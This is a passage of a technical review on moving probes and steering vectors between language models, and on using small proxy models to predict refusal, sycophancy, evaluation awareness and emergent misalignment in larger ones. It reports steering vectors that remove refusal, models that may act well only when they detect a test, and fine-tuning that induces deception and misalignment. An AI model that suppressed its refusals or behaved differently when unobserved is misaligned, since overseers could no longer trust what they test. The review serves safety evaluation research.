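A user of a distilled student can learn about its teacher only after the student writes something. Hidden states can carry information that is missing from a reply. Researchers use a small model's hidden states in two ways that are easy to confuse.

A researcher who has found a linear probe for falsehood in a small model can convert it into a direction in the production model's hidden states. This saves searching for the direction in the larger model, but the researcher must still run the production model on every prompt and read its internals. Alternatively, the researcher can run only the small model and use its hidden state to predict whether the production model will answer correctly. This second method doesn't require running the production model or reading its internals, so it is the only one of the two that works when the production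 model is closed.

Converted probes and steering vectors still help in choosing a proxy, because they test whether two models represent the same information in ways that a simple map can translate.

### How to convert a direction

Let h_S be the small model's hidden state after some layer, and h_T the production model's state after some layer, both at the same place in the same text. Researchers run the two models on thousands of neutral texts, which have nothing to do with the property of interest, and fit one map in each direction:

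h_T ≈ A·h_S + a

h_S ≈ B·h_T + b

Here A and B are matrices, and a and b are constant offsets. Maps of this form are called affine.

A steering vector v_S is a displacement, which takes the small model from h_S to h_S + v_S. The corresponding state in the production model moves by

[A·(h_S + v_S) + a] − [A·h_S + a] = A·v_S.

The offset cancels, so the vector to add in the production model is A·v_S.

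A probe w_S is a way of scoring a state. To use it on the production model, we convert the production model's state into the small model's coordinates and score the result:

w_S · h_S ≈ w_S · (B·h_T + b) = (Bᵀ·w_S) · h_T + w_S · b.

The converted probe is therefore Bᵀ·w_S, the transpose of the reverse map applied to the original probe. The last term is the same for every prompt, so it shifts all the scores equally. This leaves their ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but it affects where to put the threshold between "false" and "true".

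*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses both rules. A two-dimensional example shows why it matters not to confuse them. Suppose a state (x, y) in the small model always corresponds to (x + 5, 4y) in the production model. The matrix A then multiplies the second entry by 4, and B divides it by 4. If the steering vector and the probe are both (1, 1) in the small model, the converted steering vector is (1, 4) and the converted probe is (1, ¼).

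| | State in small model | Original score | State in production model | Score with (1, ¼) | Score with (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | (3, 2) | 5 | (8, 8) | 10 | 40 |
| Prompt 2 | (0, 4) | 4 | (5, 16) | 9 | 69 |

The correct probe raises both scores by 5 and keeps prompt 1 ahead. Using the steering rule for the probe reverses the order. Using the probe rule for the steering vector also fails. Adding the correct vector, (1, 4), to the production model's state for prompt 1 gives (9, 12), which corresponds to the intended (4, 3) in the small model. The probe rule instead produces (1, ¼), and adding that gives (9, 8.25), which corresponds to about (4, 2.06), so the second entry has hardly moved.

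If the forward map A only rotates the states, the reverse map B is its transpose, and both rules give the same vector. In Yenugula's Pythia pair, the map was mostly a rotation and one overall rescaling, even though the models' weights were not aligned. But when the two models have different widths, no B can fully undo A in both directions, so researchers fit the two maps separately.

### Siblings of different depth

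Chen and colleagues tested three pairs of models: Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The two models in each pair share a tokenizer and a developer but differ in depth. The researchers chose a layer in the smaller model, then found the layer in the larger one whose states had the strongest linear correlation with that layer's states. For Gemma, this matched layer 20 of 26 with layer 33 of 42, at about the same relative depth. For Pythia, it matched layer 3 of 6, halfway through the smaller model, with layer 4 of 12, a third of the way through the larger one.

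Chen and colleagues trained both maps together on ordinary web text, with an added penalty if converting a state to the other model and back did not return the original. To check the maps, they ran the first layers of one model, converted the state, and ran the other model's remaining layers on it. Starting in Gemma 2B and finishing in 9B gave a loss per token of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model alone and 2.36 for the 9B model alone. They describe the results as close to the original performance, which seems generous for this pair because the combination predicted text worse than the small model alone. The description is fairer for GPT-2, where the combination had a loss of 3.08 and the small model 3.07.

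Probes need much less information than next-token prediction does, and they transferred better. On average over eight classification tasks, a probe from Pythia 70M was about as accurate on the 160M model's hidden states as a probe trained on those states. The researchers also built probes from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a list of thousands. These probes usually transferred too, except on tasks about programming code and language, where they worked only after the researchers retrained them on the larger model.

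When training started from a converted sparse autoencoder, the one for the 160M model also reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less compute than training from scratch. This helps people who study the larger model, but it doesn't reduce the number of times that model has to run.

Chen and colleagues tried to steer Gemma to reply in another language when the prompt did not ask for one. Their steering vector was the difference between a model's average state on text in that language and its average state on English text. The table gives the share of 163 prompts that produced a reply in the intended language for nine of the 20 languages, along with averages calculated from the published results for each language.

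| Language | 2B, own vector | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |
| Portuguese | 76% | 9% | 62% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Danish | 42% | 65% | 14% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 55% | 0% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 2% | 1% |
| Average of 20 languages | 54% | 32% | 22% |

On average, the vectors converted from the 2B model had about 70% of the effect of the 9B model's own, but few languages were close to that average. The German vector transferred almost perfectly, while the Greek one barely transferred at all. In French, Portuguese, Italian and Dutch, the converted vectors worked far better than the 9B model's own. The 9B model must therefore contain a usable direction for French that the standard recipe did not produce at that layer.

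The table is also evidence against using the small model's response to steering to predict the large model's. Steering towards Hungarian worked on 72% of prompts in the 2B model but only 2% in the 9B model, so a developer who tested the technique only on the 2B model would have greatly overestimated how well it works on the 9B model.

Vectors for languages that are common in web text transferred better than vectors for rare ones. One likely reason is that the researchers fitted the map on mostly English text, so a direction for Czech had little effect on the total error. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well between the post-trained versions of the same two models. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the special tokens that mark conversation turns, because the map's training text contained none. This is a reason to fit a map between two deployed assistants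 on text in their chat format.

How well a direction transfers also depends on the kind of property it represents. For GPT-2, the researchers had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. They classed a sparse-autoencoder direction as structural if it was active in every version of a sentence, and as semantic otherwise. Structural directions, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Semantic directions tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Most properties that a safety researcher would want to detect, such as falsehood, are presumably semantic, so one successful transfer is weak evidence that another will succeed.

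### Why a linear map should exist at all

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that an affine map exists between the hidden states of any two models with the same tokenizer and training data. They assume that the data gives rise to a common set of features, and that each model stores a compressed version of them. If u(x) is the full set of active features for a text x, then, leaving out constants,

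h_S = P_S·u(x) and h_T = P_T·u(x),

where P_S and P_T are the two models' compression matrices. To get from h_S to h_T, we undo the first compression as far as possible and apply the second.

This explanation requires both models to use the same features with the same strength at the chosen layers, which is already much of what the hypothesis claims. It is also incomplete when the small model is the source. If P_S discards a feature that P_T keeps, a map can only guess that feature from the ones that remain. Bello and colleagues allow for an approximate match, but the approximation is likely to be worst for features that only the larger model can represent, which are the ones a user of a small proxy would most want to know about.

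The argument requires only two layers at which the same features are active, not equal depth. The main experiments again used Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Bello and colleagues paired layers at similar relative depths. In the refusal experiment, they first searched for layers at which steering worked in both models.

That experiment used a vector computed from the difference between harmless and harmful requests to stop the models from refusing, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the replies were harmful. Converted vectors had much the same effect as each model's own, in both directions. The sample of 15 replies at each steering strength was too small to detect a moderate loss of effect.

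The second experiment used multiple-choice questions about a model's own inclinations, such as whether it would work unobserved to reach its goals. For each question, the researchers computed how much the 9B model preferred one answer when steered with its own vector and with the converted one. Across questions, the two sets of preferences were highly correlated in most tasks. But both sets come from the same model answering the same questions, so the correlation would be high for any two vectors that have little effect. At a steering strength of zero, it would be exactly 1. A better test would correlate the changes that steering causes, or compare the result with that from a random vector.

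Bello and colleagues also add the map's offset to the steering vector, using A·v_S + a instead of A·v_S. In the two-dimensional example, this would turn the steering vector (1, 1) into (6, 4) instead of (1, 4). If the offset is large, all converted vectors will point in nearly the same direction, whatever behaviour they came from. Since the transfers worked, the offset may have been small in this case.

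Their direct evidence for shared features is weaker than it seems. They used the 9B model's list of 16,384 sparse-autoencoder directions to reconstruct the 2B model's list by linear regression, and report an error of about 114, much less than for random matrices. If every direction has length 1, as is usual for these lists, the total size of the 2B list is √16,384 = 128. The regression has 3,584 inputs, so even with two unrelated lists it would leave an error of about

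128 · √(1 − 3,584/16,384) ≈ 113.

The reported figure is what chance would give. The two lists come from separate training runs, so there is no reason for entry 500 in one to match entry 500 in the other. The steering results do not depend on this comparison.

### A map made from the vocabulary

If sibling models share a tokenizer, the map can also be built without running either model. Each model has an output vector for every token. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) use 100,000 tokens to fit a matrix that sends the small model's output vectors to the large model's, then apply the same matrix to steering vectors.

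An output vector works like a probe, since the model scores a token by taking the dot product of its output vector with the final state. By the rules above, a map for output vectors suits steering vectors only if it is close to a rotation. Lee and colleagues' measurements suggest that it often is. They computed the angles between 20,000 token vectors within each model and found that the pattern of angles was very similar across most sizes of GPT-2 and Llama 3. Hidden states are running sums, so a vector added at a middle layer is still partly present in the final state, which the model compares with the output vectors.

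The researchers moved vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a preference for immediate rewards, from Llama 3 1B and 3B to the 8B model. In most cases, their effects followed curves similar to those of the 8B model's own vectors. The 1B, 3B and 8B models have 16, 28 and 32 layers. Some examples compare layer 14 of the 3B model with layer 14 of the 8B model, matching layers by number rather than relative depth. Vectors for reducing toxic text also worked when moved between most sizes of GPT-2.

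Gemma 2 was the exception, with little similarity between the token vectors of its different sizes. Steering vectors for German and Spanish still transferred well between Gemma 2 2B and 9B when Chen and colleagues used a map based on hidden states. Similar token vectors therefore help when the map comes from the vocabulary, but models can share usable directions without them.

### Across families, with one pair of equal depth

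The experiments described so far used related models, but Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved both probes and steering vectors between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, which come from three different developers. They chose the layers in advance, at about 44% of each model's depth.

The three models allow a rough check on depth. Llama and Qwen both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, while Gemma has 48 layers. Llama and Qwen still differ in training data, tokenizer and topology, since most of Qwen's layers use linear attention.

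Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps on 12,800 texts drawn from Wikipedia. For probes, they measured the share of above-chance performance that survived the move:

(AUROC of converted probe − ½) / (AUROC of own probe − ½).

For steering, they divided the effect of the converted vector by the effect of the model's own vector. Since steering more strongly has a larger effect, they compared the two vectors at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

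| From and to | Layers | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 32 and 32 | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Qwen to Llama | 32 and 32 | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Llama to Gemma | 32 and 48 | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Gemma to Llama | 48 and 32 | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 32 and 48 | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
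| Gemma to Qwen | 48 and 32 | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes kept 81% to 91% of their performance when moved between models, and steering vectors kept less in 11 of the 12 cases. Transfer was not visibly better between models of equal depth. The two 32-layer models averaged 86% for probes and 69% for steering, compared with 90% and 65% for the pairs that included Gemma. With only three models, these small differences are weak evidence, but a large advantage from equal depth would probably have shown.

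The gap between probes and steering is less certain than it looks from the count of 11. Under criteria that Sadeghi and Becker set before the experiment, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive. AUROC also understates losses near its maximum. A probe whose AUROC falls from 0.96 to 0.87 keeps 81% of its above-chance performance, but if the scores for true and false statements each follow a bell curve, the distance between the curves shrinks by about 35%. Converted probes kept 65% to 79% of that distance and, by this measure, beat steering in nine of the 12 cases. Part of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which explained 48% to 70% of the variance in hidden states on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

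The experiment also confirms that the two conversion rules are not interchangeable. Probes moved into Gemma with the steering rule kept at most 17% of their performance. Steering vectors moved out of Gemma with the probe rule had almost no effect or a slightly reversed one.

Even within one model, the best probe was not the best steering vector. Let Δμ be the difference between the average states for true and false statements. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions of the form

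w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · Δμ,

where Σ describes how much the states vary within each group, I is the identity matrix and λ controls how much that variation matters. With a moderate λ, the formula gives less weight to directions in which states vary for unrelated reasons, which makes for a better probe. With a very large λ, it gives back Δμ. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as Δμ did with the same disturbance. In Gemma, Δμ barely separated true from false statements, with an AUROC of 0.60, and yet adding it changed the answers. Success at reading a property is therefore not evidence that the same vector can control it.

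Results were less favourable in an informal test of smaller models, which paired layers by the similarity of their hidden states. Between Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, a converted probe for sports news was right 97% of the time, close to the 98.6% of the 3B model's own probe. Between Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy fell to about 71% for sports news and 64% for toxicity, and was no better than guessing for sentiment. These figures are not directly comparable with Sadeghi and Becker's, because accuracy depends on the probe's threshold, and conversion can easily make that threshold unsuitable. Still, the Gemma and Qwen pair did much worse than the Llama pair despite having more similar depths (26 and 28 layers, compared with 16 and 28), which suggests that a common family matters more than a similar number of layers.

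### Predicting from the small model's states alone

Sadeghi and Becker's third property, "unknown", shows why a good converted probe is not enough to replace the production model. They asked each model 4,000 factual questions, allowed "I don't know" as a reply, and trained a probe to recognise questions that the model answered correctly in none of six attempts. Converted probes kept 89% to 96% of their performance, but agreement between the models on which questions were unknown was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65. The direction for "unknown" can therefore correspond closely in two models that fail on different questions. Someone who runs only one of the models also has to predict which questions the other can't answer.

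Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, try to make that kind of prediction. They want to send each question to a model that is likely to answer it correctly at low cost, so they need to forecast success before any of the candidates has replied. Their method has four steps:

1. An open model, the encoder, reads the question but does not write an answer.
2. The system takes the encoder's hidden state at the last token, from a layer in the upper half of the stack, and compresses it to 100 numbers.
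3. A classifier trains on questions for which the researchers already know whether the production model was right.
4. For a new question, the classifier estimates the chance that the production model will be right.

The researchers choose the encoder layer that best separates right from wrong answers, and it doesn't need to match a layer in the production model. Even a large encoder can take little compute to use this way, since it only processes text and doesn't generate any.

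The table gives the AUROC for six encoders and four of the eleven production models in the main comparison, which used 9,662 questions from ten benchmarks.

| Encoder | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.906 | 0.844 | 0.798 | 0.825 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.901 | 0.837 | 0.786 | 0.814 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 0.899 | 0.827 | 0.775 | 0.798 |
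| gpt-oss-120b | 0.865 | 0.804 | 0.748 | 0.768 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.859 | 0.793 | 0.739 | 0.755 |
| Nemotron Nano 30B | 0.850 | 0.787 | 0.735 | 0.755 |

Qwen3.5 122B was the best encoder for all eleven production models, most of which come from other developers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b predicted GPT-5 worse than Qwen's and Nvidia's large models did, even though OpenAI also developed GPT-5. There may be a small family effect for Qwen, since its 122B model beat Nemotron Super by 0.027 on Qwen3 235B and by an average of 0.013 on the other ten models. Larger encoders were not always better, as the 35B Qwen model outperformed two with about 120 billion parameters.

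Varshney and colleagues write in their introduction that an unrelated open model can predict closed models more effectively than the closed models' own states can. The comparison in the table can't support this, because none of the eleven production models served as an encoder, and outsiders cannot read the hidden states of Claude or GPT-5. The researchers also tested a mixed pool in which the models to predict included some open ones, such as gpt-oss-120b, and report that Qwen3.5 encoders again ranked among the strongest. That makes the claim plausible for some open models, but it remains a conjecture for closed ones.

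This method also needs more answers from the production model than an ordinary proxy does. Varshney and colleagues used 85% of the questions for training, so each production model had to answer about 8,200 questions before the classifier could predict the rest. But the encoder doesn't have to behave like the production model. It doesn't even have to be able to answer a question, as long as its hidden state reflects what makes the question hard.

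### How much of the signal is difficulty?

An encoder's hidden state depends only on the prompt and the encoder, so everything specific to Claude or GPT-5 comes from the labels used to train the classifier. The hidden state could therefore be useful just as a detailed description of the question, including its topic and difficulty.

Mixing benchmarks makes this kind of information very valuable. Suppose half the questions come from an easy benchmark, on which the production model is right 90% of the time, and half from a hard one, on which it is right 30% of the time. A classifier that recognises only the benchmark will place 75% of the correct answers in the easy group and 87.5% of the wrong answers in the hard group. Its AUROC is

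(0.75 + 0.875) / 2 ≈ 0.81.

This is within the range of the table, and the classifier uses no information about individual questions. The training and test questions in *LLM Router* came from the same ten benchmarks, so its classifiers could have learned to recognise the benchmarks.

Two results are consistent with a large role for difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4 was the easiest of the eleven models to predict and Gemini 2.5 Pro the hardest with every encoder, as one would expect if all the encoders pick up similar facts about the questions. The eleven models were either all right or all wrong on 38% of the questions, so a good estimate of general difficulty would be enough to predict every model's result on those questions.

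The hidden states must help to predict differences between models as well as the general difficulty of a question. If every model found the same questions hard, a router would gain little by sending one question to Claude and another to GPT-5. But Varshney and colleagues report that their router closed up to 46% of the gap in accuracy between the best single model and a perfect choice for every question. Some of these predictions may be fairly coarse. If one model is better at programming and another at chemistry, recognising the subject is enough to choose between them.

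Baselines that use only the text can show how much the hidden states add. Varshney and colleagues built more than 400 of these, using sentence embeddings, results on similar questions, readability scores and the perplexity of the question under GPT-2. They regard such signals as fragile because two questions can be close in meaning but differ greatly in difficulty. But a sentence embedding also comes from a neural network that has processed the prompt, so comparing it with hidden states means comparing better and worse representations of the same text.

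A model's own states, by contrast, can reflect what that particular model has learned. Di Cicco tested this in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), using Qwen3 4B on 444 programming tasks. A linear probe read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and predicted whether the code would pass its tests. The AUROC averaged 0.881 over 50 random splits of the tasks.

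Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, so Di Cicco checked how much of the probe's success came from prompt length. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, and more flexible models based on length did no better. Di Cicco then fitted each of the 2,560 entries of the hidden state as a linear function of length, subtracted the fitted part and retrained the probe. The AUROC fell only to 0.842, so length explains little of the probe's success.

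But length is only a rough measure of difficulty. The tasks came in easy, medium and hard tiers, and Di Cicco did not compare the probe with a predictor given only the tier. A probe on an unrelated model of similar ability might have done nearly as well, since that model's hidden states would also have distinguished easy tasks from hard ones. The router experiments used different tasks and production models, so the 0.881 does not show whether a model's own hidden states work better or worse than another model's.

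Probes on a model's own state also do not always add information beyond its output probabilities. Sadeghi and Becker's probes for "unknown" had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.95, but the model declined to answer most of the questions without a correct answer, so the probes largely predicted whether it would decline. They compared the probes with the entropy of the first answer token, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. The probes were better at identifying questions the model could answer, but in all three models they were no better than entropy at distinguishing wrong answers that the model repeated consistently from wrong answers that varied between attempts. A user with access to a production model's token probabilities might therefore get some of the same warnings without a probe, by running the model for one token.

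Other models' results control for question difficulty better than prompt length does. For each question, one can compute the share of unrelated models that answer it correctly, then measure the AUROC only among questions with similar shares. Any predictive power that remains is specific to the production model. Qwen3 4B and 8B, which have the same depth, could then show whether layer structure contributes to this remaining power, if an equally capable model of a different depth served as a comparison. None of the studies here tried this.

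## Refusal, evaluation awareness and rare behaviour across model sizes

A proxy can often predict whether a production model will answer a question correctly, because hard questions tend to be hard for both models. Refusing a request or agreeing with a user who is wrong depends more on a model's post-training. Safety testers care a great deal about such behaviours, but nearly all comparisons across model sizes report only average rates. Like average test scores, these are little help in predicting how a model will respond to a single prompt.

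### Evaluation awareness from 0.27B to 70B

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability might behave well only when it recognises a test. If the production model has it and the proxy does not, the two could behave differently in a test for that reason alone.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers built a linear probe at every layer from 203 prompts that contrast tests with ordinary use, taking the difference between the average hidden states on the two kinds of prompt. They then applied the probes to 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, each labelled as a test or as real use. A model's result was |AUROC − 0.5| at its best layer, where 0 is chance and 0.5 is perfect separation.

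The results rose with model size, and the researchers describe the trend as a power law that allows forecasts for larger models. However, they give no exponent or measure of fit, and they did not try to forecast a large model's results from smaller models in the same family. The five Gemma 3 models were the best candidates for this test, since Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 contributed only two sizes each, but the forecast would probably have failed because Gemma 3 27B departed from its family's trend. The trend is also less general than the title suggests, since the Qwen 2.5 models showed no increase with size. The researchers left these models out of the main analysis and link the lack of increase to earlier reports that Qwen had seen some benchmarks in training.

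The measure has weaknesses too. An AUROC of 0.2 counts as much as one of 0.8, although at 0.2 the probe ranks tests below real use. The score comes from the best layer, and deeper models have more layers to choose from. For gpt-oss-20b, changing only the template that wraps the prompt changed the score substantially. A high score shows only that the hidden states distinguish tests from real use, and the model may not act on the difference. Each score summarises 400 prompts, so the study provides no evidence on whether two siblings would take the same prompt for a test. The siblings all differed in depth, so the trend cannot show whether equal depth would help.

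### Refusal as a trained decision

Refusal rates are more alike within families than between them. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models on harmless and toxic prompts. Refusal rates on OR-Bench's harmless but risky-looking prompts ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% across models. Differences between generations of Llama or of Qwen were small by comparison. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that post-training shapes refusal more than architecture or size does, though the difference between families was not statistically significant (p = 0.07) with so few generations per family.

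Two models in their data have the same layers and width: the ordinary Qwen 2.5 7B assistant and R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, which DeepSeek made from a mathematics version of the same model. On OR-Bench, the Qwen assistant gave unsafe replies to 0.16% of toxic prompts, and the R1 model to 29.71%. Using either model to predict the other because of their identical structure would have given a badly wrong rate, and therefore wrong predictions for many individual prompts.

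Refusal can vary this much because a model can learn when to refuse separately from what it knows. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested Qwen3 1.7B on 784 factual questions. The model failed to answer 549 correctly. It declined to answer 147 of these, all about events after its training data ended, but made up answers to all 156 questions about earlier events that it got wrong. A cue such as a recent year, rather than uncertainty about the answer, seems to have triggered the refusals. When Kazei used a steering vector to push the hidden state away from refusal, most refusals became invented answers, but the originally correct answers stayed correct. The vector therefore affected how the reply began and not the knowledge behind it.

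Developers train this decision in different ways. Kazei notes that Llama 3's post-training included a stage that produced refusals for questions the model had answered confidently but wrongly, and that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Two models with the same knowledge could respond differently to the same question if only one had been through such a stage. The same can happen within a family when post-training differs by size. Qwen, for instance, used distillation to post-train its smaller Qwen3 models but not its largest ones.

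Reasoning models add variation between runs. For *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), researchers sampled up to 25 replies per prompt from four models and measured how much the degree of compliance, Y, varied. This variation has two parts:

Var(Y | prompt) = E[Var(Y | prompt, reasoning)] + Var(E[Y | prompt, reasoning]).

The last term, which depends on the chain of reasoning the model happens to write, was substantial in all four models. This variation lowers the noise ceiling for any prediction made from the prompt alone, so a proxy should predict the probability of refusal rather than a single yes or no.

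Evidence on individual prompts is rare, but *TenetBench* (2026) includes some. This benchmark has 279 requests that conflict with professional codes of ethics, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 187 of them. Eleven models below the top three in the benchmark's ranking made 274 refusals between them, of which 251 were on requests that Claude also refused. Treating those eleven models as proxies for Claude gives

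precision = correct warnings / all warnings = 251 / 274 ≈ 92%,

recall = correct warnings / all cases to find = 251 / (11 × 187) ≈ 12%.

A refusal by one of these models was a good sign that Claude would refuse too, since random refusals would have matched Claude's only 67% of the time. But on average, the models missed 88% of Claude's refusals. They therefore largely agreed with Claude on which requests were the most objectionable but had different thresholds for refusing. These models come from several developers, so we can't tell from the figures how much better a sibling would do.

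### Sycophancy can fall or rise with size

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user over the facts. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions, first alone and then with a user's opinion attached. Their sycophancy rate, the share of originally correct answers that became wrong when the user suggested a wrong answer, fell with model size. But larger models were no better at correcting their own wrong answers when the user suggested a different wrong one.

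These are average rates, and a small model can't always show how the production model will behave on a single question. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer, so a small proxy provides no direct evidence about it on questions that only the production model can answer correctly.

The effects of wording carried over better. Phrasing the wrong suggestion as a shared belief ("we think") was the most damaging for nearly all the models, while claims of expertise or authority mattered little. A developer could reasonably use a small model to choose which phrasings to test. But the small model may not predict which answers a phrasing will change, since Chlenski and colleagues found that when the system prompt changed, the shifts in log-odds on individual items were largely unrelated between models.

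Earlier work found the opposite trend with size. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues found that larger models repeated the user's preferred answer more often. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a later study in which both scale and instruction tuning increased sycophancy, and a comparison of 17 models in which scale strengthened resistance. The tests and the models' training differed, so these results need not contradict each other. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) tested small models that process images as well as text and found a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of size. *SyPS* (2026) reports that a 70B model was the least sensitive to social cues in the prompt, but models between 7B and 14B varied widely.

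A weak model can also appear free of sycophancy because it lacks the ability to go along with the user. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), researchers gave models hard arithmetic problems with a wrong hint. GPT-3.5 followed the hint on none of 100 problems and GPT-5.1 on eight. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 was sycophantic 24% to 32% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the skill needed to justify a wrong answer to a hard problem, because the model must invent a plausible path to it. The two models belong to different generations, so size is not the only difference, but a tester who relied on GPT-3.5's result on the hard problems would have predicted no sycophancy from GPT-5.1 on them.

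Post-training can change sycophancy more than any of these differences in size. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B from successive stages of its training, all with the same layers, width and initial weights. After the middle stage of training, 18.9% of the model's replies to a set of open-ended questions validated the user. The figure rose to 80.9% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies, and was 75.6% after the later preference training. So even a checkpoint of the production model would have been a poor proxy for this behaviour if it came from before supervised fine-tuning.

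*Perturbation Probing* (2026) compares five Qwen models and reports that resistance to sycophancy grew with size. Its resistance score rose from 2.59 for Qwen3.5 2B to 6.42 for Qwen3.5 4B, and from 13.72 for Qwen 2.5 7B to 19.34 for Qwen 2.5 14B. But Qwen3 4B, from the generation before Qwen3.5, scored 13.09, about twice as high as Qwen3.5 4B. The two 4B models differ in both their layers and their training, so either could explain the difference in scores.

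A model family may have a recognisable style of behaviour as well as a characteristic rate. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) reports that among sixty models, how a model held its position under pressure from a user, such as by giving a warning or offering an alternative, depended on its vendor. A sibling might therefore better predict how the production model will disagree than whether it will.

### Emergent misalignment

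Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated prompts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A developer who plans to fine-tune a large model might first fine-tune a small one on the same data. The small model is then a proxy for how training changes the large model, as well as for how the large model behaves.

For insecure code, that test could be falsely reassuring. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model on secure and on insecure code with two random seeds. They asked the models to complete 240 neutral sentences and scored how much worse the insecure version was. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3 235B became consistently misaligned. Severity correlated with size at r = 0.67,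 mostly because of the models above 200 billion parameters. In gpt-oss-20b, the insecure version scored better than the secure one.

The threshold depends on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all of them became misaligned, though the effect was still stronger in larger models (r = 0.90). They also cite Chua and colleagues, who found that medical data made about 42% of Qwen3 32B's answers misaligned but at most 9% of the 8B model's.

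Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size in eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on prompts outside the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

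Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

the share of the remaining room for misbehaviour that fine-tuning used up. The table gives selected averages for two pairs of siblings.

| Behaviour | Gemma 3 4B (34 layers) | Gemma 3 12B (48 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) | Qwen3 32B (64 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.217 | 0.220 | 0.236 | 0.197 |
| Deception | 0.583 | 0.587 | 0.408 | 0.334 |
| Hallucination | 0.271 | 0.200 | 0.320 | 0.262 |
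| Sycophancy | 0.005 | 0.116 | 0.223 | 0.173 |
| Dangerous content | 0.105 | 0.083 | 0.172 | 0.088 |

Here Qwen3 8B was slightly more affected than the 32B model, the reverse of what Chua and colleagues found with medical data. Its overall score was also closer to Gemma 3 12B's than to Qwen3 32B's. Scores on the individual behaviours were more similar within each family. The largest gap between siblings on any of the eight behaviours was 0.11 for Gemma and 0.08 for Qwen, while every pairing of a Gemma with a Qwen model had a gap of at least 0.18 on at least one. With only two sibling pairs and one fine-tuning run per model and dataset, this is modest evidence that a sibling can indicate which kinds of misbehaviour to expect.

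The type of layer may also matter. Qwen3.8 27B hardly changed when fine-tuned on any of the 13 datasets, with an overall score of 0.001. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned their models with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. In Qwen, these additions reached the attention weights of only 16 of the 64 layers. The other 48 combine information from different tokens by another mechanism, which LoRA left unchanged. They offer this as a possible explanation for the low score. If they are right, a proxy with ordinary attention in every layer would have greatly overestimated the effect of this kind of fine-tuning.

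Models with the same layers can still respond differently. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, the average effect was 3.74 points on a ten-point scale for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.82 for its base version, which has identical layers but no post-training. The random seed also mattered, since three of the five affected open models became significantly misaligned with only one of the two seeds. A second fine-tuning run on the production model itself could therefore produce a different result, which limits how well any smaller model can predict the outcome.

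All these figures are averages, but some evidence suggests that behaviour on individual prompts is also predictable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's hidden states on a test prompt, recorded before the harmful fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Those hidden states came from earlier versions of the same model, so we don't yet know whether a smaller model's hidden states would work too.

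### Can a model forecast its own behaviour?

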